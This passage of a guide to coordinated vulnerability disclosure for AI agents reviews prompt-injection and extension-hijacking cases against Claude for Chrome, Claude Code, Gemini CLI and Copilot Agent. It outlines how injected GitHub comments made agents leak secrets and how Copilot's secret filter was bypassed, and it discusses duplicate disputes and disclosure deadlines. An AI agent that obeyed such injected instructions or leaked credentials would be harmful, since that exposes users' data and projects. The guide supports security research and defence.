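Nobody outside Anthropic has the earlier report to compare with LayerX's. However, Anthropic's reply named the faulty component and the planned change, which LayerX could check. ClaudeBleed used a message handler that Anthropic said it was removing, so one fix would have resolved both reports, and it was reasonable on 28 April to call ClaudeBleed a duplicate.

Version 1.0.70 made LayerX's report more valuable because the report showed that the approval step was only a partial fix. It still didn't describe a separate flaw, and the earlier report that covered it was still open, as Anthropic later told Manifold. Under a rule like Microsoft's, a company could pay for LayerX's information even though the report was a duplicate.

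The forged click is harder to classify because it went through different code. Claude's extension has a script of its own on claude.ai that watches for clicks on the task button, whereas ClaudeBleed sent messages to the extension directly. Judging by the published descriptions, the possible repairs overlap only in part:

| Change to the extension | Effect on ClaudeBleed | Effect on the forged click |
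|---|---|---|
| Remove the message handler | Stops the original attack | Probably none |
| Limit outside callers to nine tasks | Stops attackers from writing their own prompts | Limits the attacker to the nine tasks |
| Reject clicks made by scripts | None | Stops it |
| Stop claude.ai from starting anything in the extension | Stops it | Stops it |

Counted by component, these are two flaws. They count as one only if Anthropic makes a change like the one in the last row. In May, Anthropic said a complete fix was pending, and it could reasonably expect that fix to cover the click too. But it then marked the earlier report as resolved while the click still worked, so keeping Manifold's report closed was no longer justified. Anthropic should then have reopened Manifold's report or treated it as a new one.

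Manifold's work also looks more like a test of the May repair than an independent rediscovery. Its head of research, Ax Sharma, had commented on ClaudeBleed in CyberScoop's article, so the firm knew of the earlier finding. The report is therefore good evidence that the repair was incomplete, but only weakly suggests that attackers had found the same weakness independently.

The permission flaw needed its own change, so Anthropic reasonably didn't call it a duplicate. "Informative" also fits Manifold's description, since the firm had no attack an outsider could carry out. But LayerX had used a rogue extension to open a panel with approvals off in version 1.0.70, only two versions before the one Manifold reported. LayerX attributes this to the way the panel starts and doesn't identify the exact setting, so the two firms may have found different defects. If they found the same one, outsiders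 had been able to reach it only weeks earlier, which would be a good reason to make Manifold's change even without a current attack.

### One root cause or a missing line of code

Anthropic can fairly argue that everything LayerX and Manifold found comes from one design decision, to treat activity on claude.ai as the user's own. If it patched each route separately, researchers could keep finding new ones, so one complete repair might be wiser.

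That repair is not simple. LayerX proposes authentication tokens to show that a message is genuine, but a rogue script in the same page might be able to copy a token or get the page to use it. LayerX also suggests tying each approval to one specific action, so that nobody can reuse it. This would strengthen the approval step but not stop an outsider from starting the request.

Manifold proposes a single line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. This would probably be a partial fix too, because a script that controls the page can trick a person into really clicking. But it would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated and make similar attacks harder to carry out without the user noticing. Anthropic could have added the line while it worked on the larger repair, but it released eight versions without it, and none of the published accounts gives a technical reason.

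The need for a rogue extension justifies a lower severity rating better than it justifies leaving the flaw unfixed. A victim has to install the extension first, and malicious extensions can already do harm on any page they can reach. But an extension with access only to claude.ai can't normally open the user's Gmail or Google Drive. In ClaudeBleed, it gained that access through Claude. LayerX points out that Chrome's security model exists partly to stop one extension from gaining another's powers.

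Other companies, and Anthropic itself, have paid for attacks with the same requirement. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) described how the firm Forever Security used one extension to attack five AI products. The extension took over the web page from which each assistant accepted commands. Three of the results show how differently vendors and scoring bodies can value such a flaw:

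| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | $7,000 | 8.8 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the AI agent | $5,000 | 4.2 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the AI agent | $600 | No CVE entry |

The bounty figures and the Claude finding both come from Forever Security's own account. Google's larger payment makes sense because the attack on Chrome reached the user's files and camera. The reason control of the agent earned $5,000 in Edge but $600 in Claude is less clear. Anthropic's payment shows that a report can earn a bounty even if the attack needs a rogue extension. It doesn't prove that Anthropic treated Manifold inconsistently, since Forever Security may have used another component or reported its flaw earlier.

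Anthropic had also accepted such a report a week before it heard from Manifold. On 14 May, Forever Security reported that an extension with control of claude.ai could send commands to Claude's desktop application through Dispatch, a feature for assigning it work from another device. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman says Anthropic acknowledged the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. He argues that other Claude features still accept a logged-in web session as proof of the user's wishes.

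This makes "one root cause" a risky basis for closing reports. If the cause were any trust in claude.ai, it would also cover the Dispatch flaw, even though the fix there was to remove a different feature from a different product. Anthropic would have a stronger basis if it defined the cause as the extension's failure to check who started a task. That would still connect ClaudeBleed with the forged click, but Anthropic could then test both attacks before declaring the problem fixed.

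### Which earlier report Anthropic meant

Published accounts disagree about which earlier report covered the forged click. The Hacker News identifies it as the ClaudeBleed report, but also refers to an internal report that Anthropic marked as resolved. TechRadar mentions only an "existing internal report". Malwarebytes writes that Anthropic closed both of Manifold's reports as resolved. The Hacker News gives more detail and is probably right that Anthropic closed one as already tracked and the other as informative.

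The remaining difference may be one of wording. Anthropic had already closed LayerX's submission as a duplicate, so the report that "remains open" was probably the older one it duplicated, or an internal ticket tracking the whole problem. Anthropic staff might have called either one "the ClaudeBleed report". The open report was probably not Koi's, because that case had closed in February with all its issues resolved.

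If this is right, Anthropic closed Manifold's report under one that had replaced LayerX's, and the public doesn't know who wrote that report or what it described. It might have covered every way claude.ai could start a task, or only the message handler. If it covered every way, Anthropic's decision about the forged click would be much easier to defend.

The word "resolved" is just as hard to interpret from outside. Anthropic may have considered the May changes sufficient and accepted the remaining risk, moved the rest of the work to another ticket, or closed the covering report without retesting the forged click. The Hacker News notes that nobody outside the company can tell whether a fix was still coming.

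### Claude for Chrome after July

Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August and made it available on all paid plans. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) mentions built-in defences against prompt injection. Defences that look for hostile text on web pages would presumably do little against a forged click, because the click loads Anthropic's own prompt.

It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has since fixed either of the flaws Manifold found. A researcher who wants to report the forged click again should first test the current version, since the July results apply only to version 1.0.80. Until a fix is confirmed, users can protect themselves by keeping approvals on and removing any extension they don't trust with access to claude.ai. Malwarebytes also suggested disabling Claude for Chrome on computers that handle sensitive mail or business accounts.

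## Challenging a closed report

LayerX and Manifold could check Anthropic's answers because anyone can download Claude for Chrome and read its code. A researcher who tests a hosted agent often gets only a label and a sentence or two of explanation. The researcher should ask the vendor a few specific questions before contesting the label, because the answers may show there is nothing to contest.

### Five questions for the vendor

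Take the invented email assistant again. A researcher reports that a hidden instruction leaks data through a link preview, and the vendor closes the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about images. The researcher can ask five questions, and the vendor can answer all of them without showing anyone the earlier report:

| Question | An answer that keeps the earlier report private |
|---|---|
| When did the earlier report arrive? | The date, and whether it came from outside or from the vendor's own staff |
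| Which component does it cover? | "The code that loads images" |
| Will the planned fix stop my demonstration? | Yes or no, after an engineer has run the demonstration against the fix |
| When will the fix ship? | A month or a release, or a plain statement that the vendor has no date or no plan |
| May I publish? | Yes, no, or a date |

If the earlier reporter found a wider problem, a full answer to the question about the component would reveal that person's work. The vendor can avoid this by confirming only that the earlier report includes link previews. But a vendor could give that answer just by repeating the later reporter's own words, so it proves little. The question about the fix is more useful because the answer is a prediction that the later reporter can check after the release.

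Asking to see the earlier report will probably fail. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* says the platform no longer adds outside researchers to original reports, for security and privacy reasons, although its page on duplicates still describes this as an option for vendors.

Official advice encourages vendors to answer questions like these. HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* tells them to give specific technical reasons when they close a report. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain recommended that vendors give researchers regular progress updates and share fixes with them for validation (*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, 2026). The advice is voluntary and doesn't specifically mention duplicates. But the sender of a duplicate also has a working demonstration, so including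 them gives the vendor an extra tester.

HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* requires researchers to get the vendor's explicit approval before publishing a report, even one closed as duplicate, informative or not applicable. Vendors can choose a setting that rules out publication for every report, so the researcher should check which setting applies.

### Six options and the evidence each needs

A researcher would normally try the options below in order, from the least to the most confrontational. If attackers are already using the flaw, there may not be time for all of them.

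| Option | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Accept the closure | The vendor's answer that a specific fix will stop the demonstration |
| Supply a distinguishing test | A result showing that the attack would survive the fix for the earlier report |
| Retest after the next release | The vendor's permission, and the original attack run on the new version under the same conditions |
| Ask the platform to mediate | The unanswered questions or the rejected test, and the rule or promise the vendor has broken |
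| Go to a coordinator | A working demonstration, serious impact, and a record of attempts to work with the vendor |
| Announce a deadline | The same record, a recent test result, and the publication terms that the researcher accepted |

### When a challenge is mistaken

Challenging a duplicate closure is a mistake if only the wording of the attack is new, and usually a mistake if only the entry point is new. But if the vendor plans only to filter out the reported wording, the researcher can send paraphrases of the attack as evidence that the fix won't work, and ask for credit or a bonus.

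Some other common arguments are also weak:

- "The attack still works." If the earlier report is still open, this shows only that the vendor hasn't released the fix yet.
- "My version does more damage." Greater damage may justify a higher severity rating or an extra payment. If one fix stops both attacks, though, the report is still a duplicate.
- "Here is another demonstration." A vendor that has accepted the risk already agrees that the attack works. The researcher needs a new fact, such as a victim who never switched on the risky setting, or a safeguard of the vendor's own that fails.

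Weak challenges can also limit a researcher's ability to make later ones. HackerOne can withdraw mediation from people who abuse it, and Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* allows only two formal requests per submission.

### A test that separates two flaws

Once the vendor has named its planned fix, the researcher can sometimes simulate it. For example, if the fix for the earlier report is to block images, the researcher can switch off remote images in a test account and run both the image attack and the link-preview attack. If the image attack now fails in all 20 trials while the link-preview attack works in 12 of 20, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the link preview needs its own fix.

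The researcher should also test directly whether data can get out, by asking the assistant to preview an unapproved address while images are still off. If the product has no image setting, the researcher can ask the vendor to run the comparison on its own test version.

This kind of test is reliable only if it accurately imitates the vendor's planned fix, so the researcher should ask about that fix before designing the test. For example, if the vendor plans one address check for both images and link previews, switching off images imitates the wrong fix, and the duplicate label may be correct.

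If the agent's code is available, reading it may help a researcher challenge a closed report more than running more trials would. Security researcher Aonan Guan appears to have got a report reopened this way.

### Comment and Control: one attack pattern, three vendors

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Its GitHub Actions service runs tasks automatically when, for example, somebody proposes a change or files an issue (a bug report or request). Many projects use it to run AI agents, which need secrets such as access tokens and keys to paid AI services.

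Guan found that outsiders could give such an agent instructions by writing them in the title of a proposed change, in an issue or in a comment. The instructions could make the agent post its secrets on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. He called the attack "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" channels that attackers use to direct hacked computers. He first found it in Anthropic's agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test it on two others. He published the results on 15 April in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026).

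| Vendor and agent | First response | Payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code for flaws | Accepted the report and rated it critical | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google: Gemini CLI Action, which does routine coding tasks | Accepted the report | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
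| GitHub: Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve issues | Closed the report as informative | $500 after reopening it | Announced no specific change |

Anthropic received its report in October 2025. According to The Next Web, the company asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him. Evidence of greater impact can change a severity rating, though it did so only slightly here.

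Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This is a weak defence for a tool meant to read code that strangers may have written. A better argument for Anthropic is that GitHub, by default, doesn't give secrets to tasks triggered by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project. A project is exposed in this way only if it overrides that default, so advice in the documentation is a sensible part of the response, although it helps only the people who read it.

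Anthropic blocked a command that lists running programs, but Guan points out that another common command reveals the same secrets. He recommends allowing the agent only the tools that a code review needs. Google's change was also a partial fix. Guan told SecurityWeek that the Gemini agent kept the same tools, so a hijacked agent could do as much damage as before (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

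The payments bear little relation to how severe the vendors judged the flaws to be. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it scored 9.4 out of 10, while GitHub paid $500 for one it had said posed no significant risk. The published accounts don't explain the difference. Another vendor's award for a similar attack is therefore weak evidence for a researcher contesting a payment, especially since each agent had different safeguards.

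Anthropic, Google and GitHub maintain different agents, so Google couldn't have closed the report it received as a duplicate of Anthropic's. Even if one company had owned all three agents, the same pattern would have required different repairs. Anthropic had to restrict the tools of a reviewing agent, whereas GitHub had to find out why several restrictions it had already built failed.

### What changed GitHub's decision

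Copilot Agent had three safeguards that the other two lacked. One filtered secrets out of the environment where the agent ran commands, another scanned the agent's output for secrets, and a firewall limited where it could send data. Guan bypassed all three. The attack required a victim to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot, but the victim could not see the malicious instructions on the issue page.

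GitHub closed the report as informative. It called the flaw "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and said it couldn't reproduce the attack. But if GitHub never saw the attack work, it had little basis for deciding that this was the issue it already knew about.

Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code. He had identified the function that removes secrets before the agent runs a command, and had extracted the list of what it removes. This showed that GitHub intended to keep those secrets away from the agent's commands. The function removed them from the commands themselves, but neighbouring programs still held them, and the agent's commands could inspect those programs. GitHub then reopened the report, marked it as resolved and paid Guan in March 2026.

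GitHub hasn't said which evidence persuaded it, but both of its objections can be answered from the code. An engineer could confirm the gap in the filter by reading the function, without waiting for the model to follow a hidden instruction. The attack also broke a security policy written into the code. The product has a filter specifically to prevent token leaks, so it is hard to argue that leaking one is harmless.

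GitHub still described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation". It said the exposure was "a known consequence of the current runtime design" and that it was looking for ways to restrict it further. This description is plausible, because Copilot needs some credentials to do its work, and the programs that hold them ran where the agent's commands could inspect them. GitHub would have to change the system's design to separate those programs from the agent's commands, since adding another name to the filter's list wouldn't help.

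Guan's evidence changed what GitHub was willing to do about the report, but GitHub still claimed to have already known about the flaw. GitHub presented the $500 as thanks for a thoughtful submission that had "sparked some great internal discussions", so the payment doesn't prove that the finding was new. Guan's account gives no date or ticket for the earlier discovery, so outsiders can't check GitHub's claim.

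Calling a flaw "architectural" describes how much work a repair would take, but it doesn't mean that no repair is needed. A researcher who gets this answer should ask what the vendor will do in the meantime and whether it will warn users. None of the three vendors had published a security advisory when The Next Web covered the case.

### Retesting after a release

If the vendor rejects the distinguishing test but promises a fix, retesting the next release may settle the dispute. The researcher should ask now for permission, because HackerOne forbids retesting a flaw without the vendor's approval. The rule presumably also applies to rerunning an attack that the vendor says it couldn't reproduce. The researcher could write, "Please tell me when the fix is out and confirm that I may run the original demonstration against it."

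The retest has to use the original attack before any new variation. If the attack fails, testing the vulnerable component directly shows whether the vendor has fixed it or the model just didn't follow the injected instructions this time. Manifold's comparison of Claude for Chrome releases was strong evidence because it showed that the relevant code had not changed.

Guan's remarks about Anthropic are weaker evidence of this kind. He told SecurityWeek that his attack should still work in principle with some changes, but he hadn't tried a complete bypass after the fix. His reasoning is good, since the agent still had more tools than it needed, but he would probably have to show that the agent still leaks a secret to get a new report accepted.

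If someone could still make Copilot leak its secrets, that would justify a new report citing Guan's, because GitHub marked Guan's report as resolved. GitHub might answer that this is the same known limitation, but then it should explain why it called the first report resolved.

### Mediation at HackerOne

HackerOne expects the researcher to ask the vendor for an update first. If the vendor doesn't answer within five business days, the researcher can press a "Request mediation" button on the report. The researcher can also request mediation if the vendor has answered but the two sides still disagree.

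Several limits in HackerOne's rules can block a request:

- The researcher needs a "signal" above zero. Signal is HackerOne's score for the quality of someone's past reports.
- HackerOne won't mediate a report that has been closed for more than three months.
- It doesn't accept requests about vendors on its basic plan unless HackerOne also does their triage. Where it doesn't do a vendor's triage, mediation can be slower and more limited.

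The signal rule protects mediators from many poor complaints, but it also excludes some people with good ones. A report labelled "informative" earns no reputation, so a newcomer whose first valid report gets that label presumably can't ask HackerOne to review it. The three-month limit can also run out while the researcher waits for a promised release, so it may be better to request mediation before the limit and say that a retest is pending.

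A request should deal with one report and state the disagreement and the outcome the researcher wants. HackerOne asks for references to the programme's scope or its own guidelines and, where possible, similar reports that ended differently. It discourages long AI-generated descriptions of possible impact. For the link-preview report, a good request might read: "The vendor says this duplicates a report about images. With images blocked, my attack still works in 12 of 20 trials. I would like the vendor to confirm that its planned fix covers link previews, or to reopen the report."

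In HackerOne's sample request, the researcher argues that the later report involves a different endpoint and has a broader impact. For prompt injection, this argument is incomplete because one fix can cover both endpoints. It is more convincing to show that the fix planned for the earlier report would not resolve the later one.

After a request, HackerOne emails the vendor and asks it to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, staff with a background in security analysis review the report and may contact both sides. According to HackerOne, these staff can bring in its triage team to correct the report if the vendor uses its triage service, and can recommend changes to other vendors. At its own discretion, HackerOne may also pay the researcher from its "Make It Right" fund if it concludes that somebody mishandled the report.

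HackerOne's mediators are not fully independent, because vendors are its customers and its own triage staff may have made the disputed decision. They should still be able to help with duplicates, since they can discuss the earlier report with the vendor without showing it to the researcher. The vendor itself may offer no other way to appeal. GitLab's support staff, for example, tell researchers that support can't override triage decisions and send them back to the report or to HackerOne's mediators (GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*).

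### Formal requests at Bugcrowd

Bugcrowd's "Request a Response" feature lets researchers ask for an update or a new evaluation. Researchers can probably use it to contest a duplicate label, although Bugcrowd's rules don't currently list "duplicate" as an eligible state. A duplicate takes on the state of the original report, and Bugcrowd named "Duplicate State" as one of the reasons for a request when it announced the feature.

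Researchers challenging a closed report should address the request to Bugcrowd's staff. The announcement listed seven categories for requests to Bugcrowd, including one for insisting that an issue is reproducible, but only "Requesting Update" and "Other" for requests to the vendor.

A researcher can have two requests open at once across all submissions. Bugcrowd's *Request a Response Enhancements* (2025) introduced a ten-business-day expiry for unanswered requests and extended the feature to informational reports. A withdrawn request still counts towards the limit of two per submission, and an expired one presumably does too. If the distinguishing test is nearly ready, it is better to wait for it than to use the first request to ask for an update.

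In September 2025, Bugcrowd was also testing an appeals process in which a different, senior engineer reviews the decision. Bugcrowd's *Making an Appeal on a Submission* lists "Duplicate" among the possible reasons for an appeal. Researchers can appeal each submission once, if it is no more than a year old. Not every researcher had access to the trial, so anyone who can't see the option has to ask Bugcrowd's support staff.

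### Taking the case to CERT/CC

CERT/CC coordinates repairs and doesn't rule on bounties or report labels. It is most useful when a vendor has stopped answering or has refused to fix a flaw that endangers many people. According to its *General Policy Questions*, about two weeks without a reply from the vendor is a reason to consider a case. According to *Report a Vulnerability*, CERT/CC gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors, safety, important infrastructure or sectors new to vulnerability disclosure, and it may help when coordination breaks down.

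Comment and Control would have been a strong candidate by those criteria, because it affected three vendors and several kinds of credentials, and Guan had working demonstrations. The link-preview report would be a weaker candidate, because it concerns a single product and the vendor is still replying.

CERT/CC often declines reports that have low severity scores, concern products with few users, or lack a demonstration or proposed patch. It also generally declines when the reporter only wants a CVE number or wants it to publish a flaw whose disclosure others have already largely coordinated. A researcher whose report was closed as a duplicate should therefore show that nobody is fixing the problem, since complaining that someone else received the credit won't be enough.

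CERT/CC sends reports to the vendor and includes the reporter's name unless the reporter asks it not to. The notice it later publishes can include a statement from the vendor, and under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC will not withhold that statement just because it disagrees with the vendor. This suits a dispute like GitHub's, since readers could see both the researcher's evidence and the vendor's reasons for calling the flaw a design limitation.

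Before contacting a coordinator, the researcher should reread the vendor's confidentiality rules. Anthropic's rules also cover disclosure to third parties, so it is safer to ask the company to agree before bringing in CERT/CC.

Researchers who want CISA itself to act must report through its new platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026, according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

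### Announcing a deadline

A researcher who has tried everything else can notify the vendor of their plan to publish on a fixed date. This conflicts with HackerOne's approval rule, and HackerOne also forbids threats to publish. Someone who uses such a threat to get a bounty may permanently lose their account.

It makes sense to file an ordinary disclosure request first, with a reason for publishing. If the request is still pending after 30 days, HackerOne's support staff can take it up. CERT/CC, by contrast, regards reporters as the owners of their information and free to publish it at any time. Researchers are still bound by terms they have already accepted elsewhere, so anyone who cares more about publication than payment should compare the terms before choosing where to file.

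If the researcher still decides to set a publication date, the notice to the vendor should include the date, the latest test result and a description of which details will be withheld. It should not request money. The researcher should also invite the vendor to correct errors in a draft. CERT/CC suggests that when it declines a case and the vendor can't be reached, researchers publish just enough for users to understand the problem and protect themselves, without a complete working attack. In Guan's case, that might have meant telling projects to remove unnecessary tools and secrets from their agents, which they could do without waiting for any of the three vendors.

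## How long to wait before publishing

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has long given vendors 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic adopted the same deadline for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. In November 2026, both announced a move to shorter deadlines, because a flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months now that AI can find it too.

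### The deadlines of CERT/CC, Project Zero and Anthropic

These deadlines apply only to cases the three organisations handle themselves, but an independent researcher can cite them when a vendor asks how the researcher chose a publication date.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic, for flaws Claude finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 otherwise |
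| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| The vendor fixes it early | No change | No change, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication | Publication after the patch, with full details usually 30 days later (45 under the old policy) |
| The vendor needs longer | Negotiable, especially for changes to a standard or the core of an operating system | Rare exceptions, five in 12 years | 14 more days if a fix is under way, or longer for unusually complex repairs |

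CERT/CC waits 45 days from the initial report before publishing, though under its guidance for vendors the period starts when it first tries to contact them. The two dates should usually be close, since CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as it can. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter period would help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no prospect of publication tend to release everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

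Until November, if a vendor met the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users had time to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that the team dropped this extra time because attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of safety. Project Zero now publishes on day 90 whether or not the vendor has patched the flaw. If somebody else publishes the details first, Project Zero releases its own immediately.

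Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for changing the timelines. Models can help write fixes, so vendors can work faster, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscoveries but gives no figures. It also admits that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Schneier's point about threats to publish applies here, since a deadline puts little pressure on a vendor if the reporter lets it pass.

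Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* does not generally cover outside reports about Anthropic's own products. People who send those reports need the company's written permission to publish, and there is no limit on how long they may have to wait for it. But other researchers' models can rediscover a flaw in Claude for Chrome as easily as Claude can rediscover one in other companies' software, and Anthropic can use Claude to write the fix. It is hard to see why Anthropic should have no deadline when other companies get 30 or 45 days.

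### Which reasons for waiting apply to a hosted agent

Once a researcher has confirmed a server-side fix for a hosted agent, waiting another 30 days to publish protects hardly anyone, because users have no patch to install. But old copies of a browser extension, or of a coding agent on the user's own computer, can remain in use after a fix is available. That was why Anthropic reopened the ShadowPrompt report after releasing a fixed extension.

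The vendor still needs time to build and test the fix. Adding a missing address check might take days or weeks, and a vendor can usually undo a bad server update more quickly than a bad operating-system update. It can also switch off a feature while engineers repair it, so a seven-day deadline is realistic when attackers are already using the flaw. Training the model further takes longer and has no obvious end, so a deadline can't reasonably require the vendor to finish it.

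Some delay comes from other companies. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream gap", in which the maker of a component has released a fix but the companies that use the component haven't yet put it into their products. A hosted assistant that relies on another company's model or connector can have the same problem. The researcher should therefore report at the start to every company that has to make a change, so that each has the full period.

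The risk of rediscovery applies fully to hosted agents, and probably more strongly than to ordinary software. The need to keep vendors working on the problem applies too. In an FAQ last updated in July 2025, Project Zero (2019) says that before it set deadlines, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Of the 2,131 reports it had made with a 90-day deadline by that July, it had published only 95 without a patch, because vendors nearly always met the deadline, sometimes with a short extension. But engineers could remove most of those flaws, so the record is weak evidence about flaws that have no complete fix.

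Project Zero's new rule also helps with prompt injection because a researcher who follows it can decide when to publish without first settling whether a text filter counts as a fix. Silvanovich says the team often had to write to a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and that this was especially hard for code that outsiders can't see. The team will now track and report the state of the fix, but the publication date won't depend on it.

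According to Silvanovich, vendors' main objection to an immediate cut to the deadline was that it would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to make repairs faster. Partly for that reason, Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps. Vendors also warned that they might have to repair a minor flaw with a deadline before a serious flaw without one, and that a vendor that can't meet a deadline might stop trying. For an AI agent, a researcher can reduce the last two risks by tying the deadline to a change the vendor can make. For example, the researcher could ask the vendor to stop the assistant from sending data to unapproved addresses within 45 days, which is demanding but realistic, rather than to stop prompt injection, which is impossible in that time.

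Project Zero uses the same deadline for every flaw because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic allows an extra 15 days for less serious flaws and generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer can gain time by rating a flaw lower. A single deadline seems better for AI agents, since the vendors in Comment and Control rated similar attacks so differently.

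### Five published cases

The table shows how long researchers and vendors took in five cases. Capsule Security found ShareLeak, a flaw in agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Text in a SharePoint form could make these agents leak data. Comment and Control has three rows because Aonan Guan reported it to three vendors.

| Case | Reported | Vendor's change | Details published | Days from report to publication |
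|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | 26 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 (extension); 19 February (Arkose's puzzle) | March 2026 | 65 to 95 |
| ClaudeBleed | 27 April 2026 | 6 May 2026, partial | 7 May 2026 | 10 |
| Manifold's findings | 21 May 2026 | None by 14 July 2026 | Mid-July 2026 | About 50 |
| Comment and Control, Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025, partial | 15 April 2026 | 180 |
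| Comment and Control, Google | 29 October 2025 | Date unknown, partial | 15 April 2026 | 168 |
| Comment and Control, GitHub | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026, details unknown | 15 April 2026 | 66 |
| ShareLeak | Unknown | 15 January 2026 | By 16 April 2026 | Unknown |

Koi gives the dates for ShadowPrompt up to the fix, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the month of publication. LayerX gives the dates of its report and of Anthropic's change, and Rankiteo's *Claude Chrome Extension Flaw Lets Malicious Extensions Steal Gmail and Google Drive* gives the publication date. The dates for Manifold come from The Hacker News. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* lists a fix by GitHub for Comment and Control on 4 March, although GitHub announced no specific change.

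*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* gives the date of the ShareLeak patch. Microsoft's official record of the flaw, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared a week later, and ThreatCluster had indexed the details by 16 April. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 December 2025, but companies can reserve numbers in advance, so that date doesn't establish when Capsule's report arrived.

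Where the dates are known, each vendor that changed its product did so within 39 days of hearing about the problem, counting Arkose's time from Koi's separate report to it. A 45-day deadline would have allowed time for all these changes, though several were only partial.

However, these cases are not a representative sample of all reports, because somebody chose to publish them. A researcher is more likely to write about an alarming demonstration or a bad dispute than about a routine repair, and reports that researchers agreed to keep secret don't appear. The dates can show that a vendor can act within a few weeks, but not how often vendors do.

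LayerX published ClaudeBleed much sooner than any of the three organisations' ordinary deadlines would have required. It published one day after Anthropic's partial fix, and its timeline lists no separate report of the ways round that fix. Its account warned users that "Act without asking" was dangerous, which they could act on at once. But no source reports that attackers were using the flaw, so waiting another two weeks would probably have been better.

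Comment and Control has the opposite problem. A 90-day deadline from Guan's report to Anthropic would have fallen on 15 January 2026, more than three weeks before he reported the Copilot attack to GitHub. If he had published then, anyone could have tried the same pattern on Copilot before GitHub knew about it. A single publication date for all three vendors was sensible, but it made users of Anthropic's tool wait 180 days for publication. When one pattern may affect several products, it is worth testing the others early and sending the reports close together. Anthropic's policy for such patterns is to try to notify every affected party before publication.

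### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published about one flaw a day in AI products, most of them coding agents. Vendors had fixed many of the flaws before publication. One aim of the series was to draw attention to vendors that didn't respond (Embrace the Red, *The Month of AI Bugs*, 2025).

*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first 15 posts, which covered ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Google's Jules, and an Anthropic tool that gives models access to files. The vendor had fixed the flaw in Amp, and those in Cursor and Copilot had CVE numbers, which usually accompany a fix. But Rehberger also published flaws that vendors had not fixed after 90 or 120 days, so that users could protect themselves. Willison wrote that this happened in "an alarming number of cases" but gave no count.

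He thought most of the unfixed flaws could not be fixed without making the product much less useful. Devin, for instance, had a browser and a command line, and an attacker could use either to send data out. Its maker couldn't remove them, because a coding agent needs both.

Many of the other flaws had a part that could be fixed. Judging by Willison's summaries, at least seven of the 15 each resulted from one narrow rule. ChatGPT would load images from any address under a Microsoft domain where anybody can rent storage. Claude Code ran a few network commands without asking permission, and those commands could send data out. Copilot could edit the settings file that controlled its own approvals. An engineer can correct rules like these without waiting for a model that better resists prompt injection.

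Embrace the Red argues that vendors should triage and fix flaws faster because attackers now have AI too. Project Zero and Anthropic gave a similar reason when they cut their deadlines more than a year later. The series also includes a flaw in Anthropic's file tool that another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported.

The argument for shorter periods is good for the narrow rules, but it is different for products like Devin. If a vendor has decided to accept a risk, a 30-day deadline is no more likely to produce a fix than a 120-day one. However, users learn 90 days sooner that they need to limit what the agent can reach.

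### When two researchers report the same flaw

Suppose Ana reports a leak in an email assistant on day 0. Ben reports the same leak on day 60, and the vendor closes his report as a duplicate. Ben normally gives vendors 90 days. His publication date depends on which report he counts from:

| Ben's rule | Publication | Time the vendor has had |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days from Ana's report | Day 90 | 90 days |
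| 90 days from his own report | Day 150 | 150 days |
| Silence until a fix | The day of the fix, or never | No limit |

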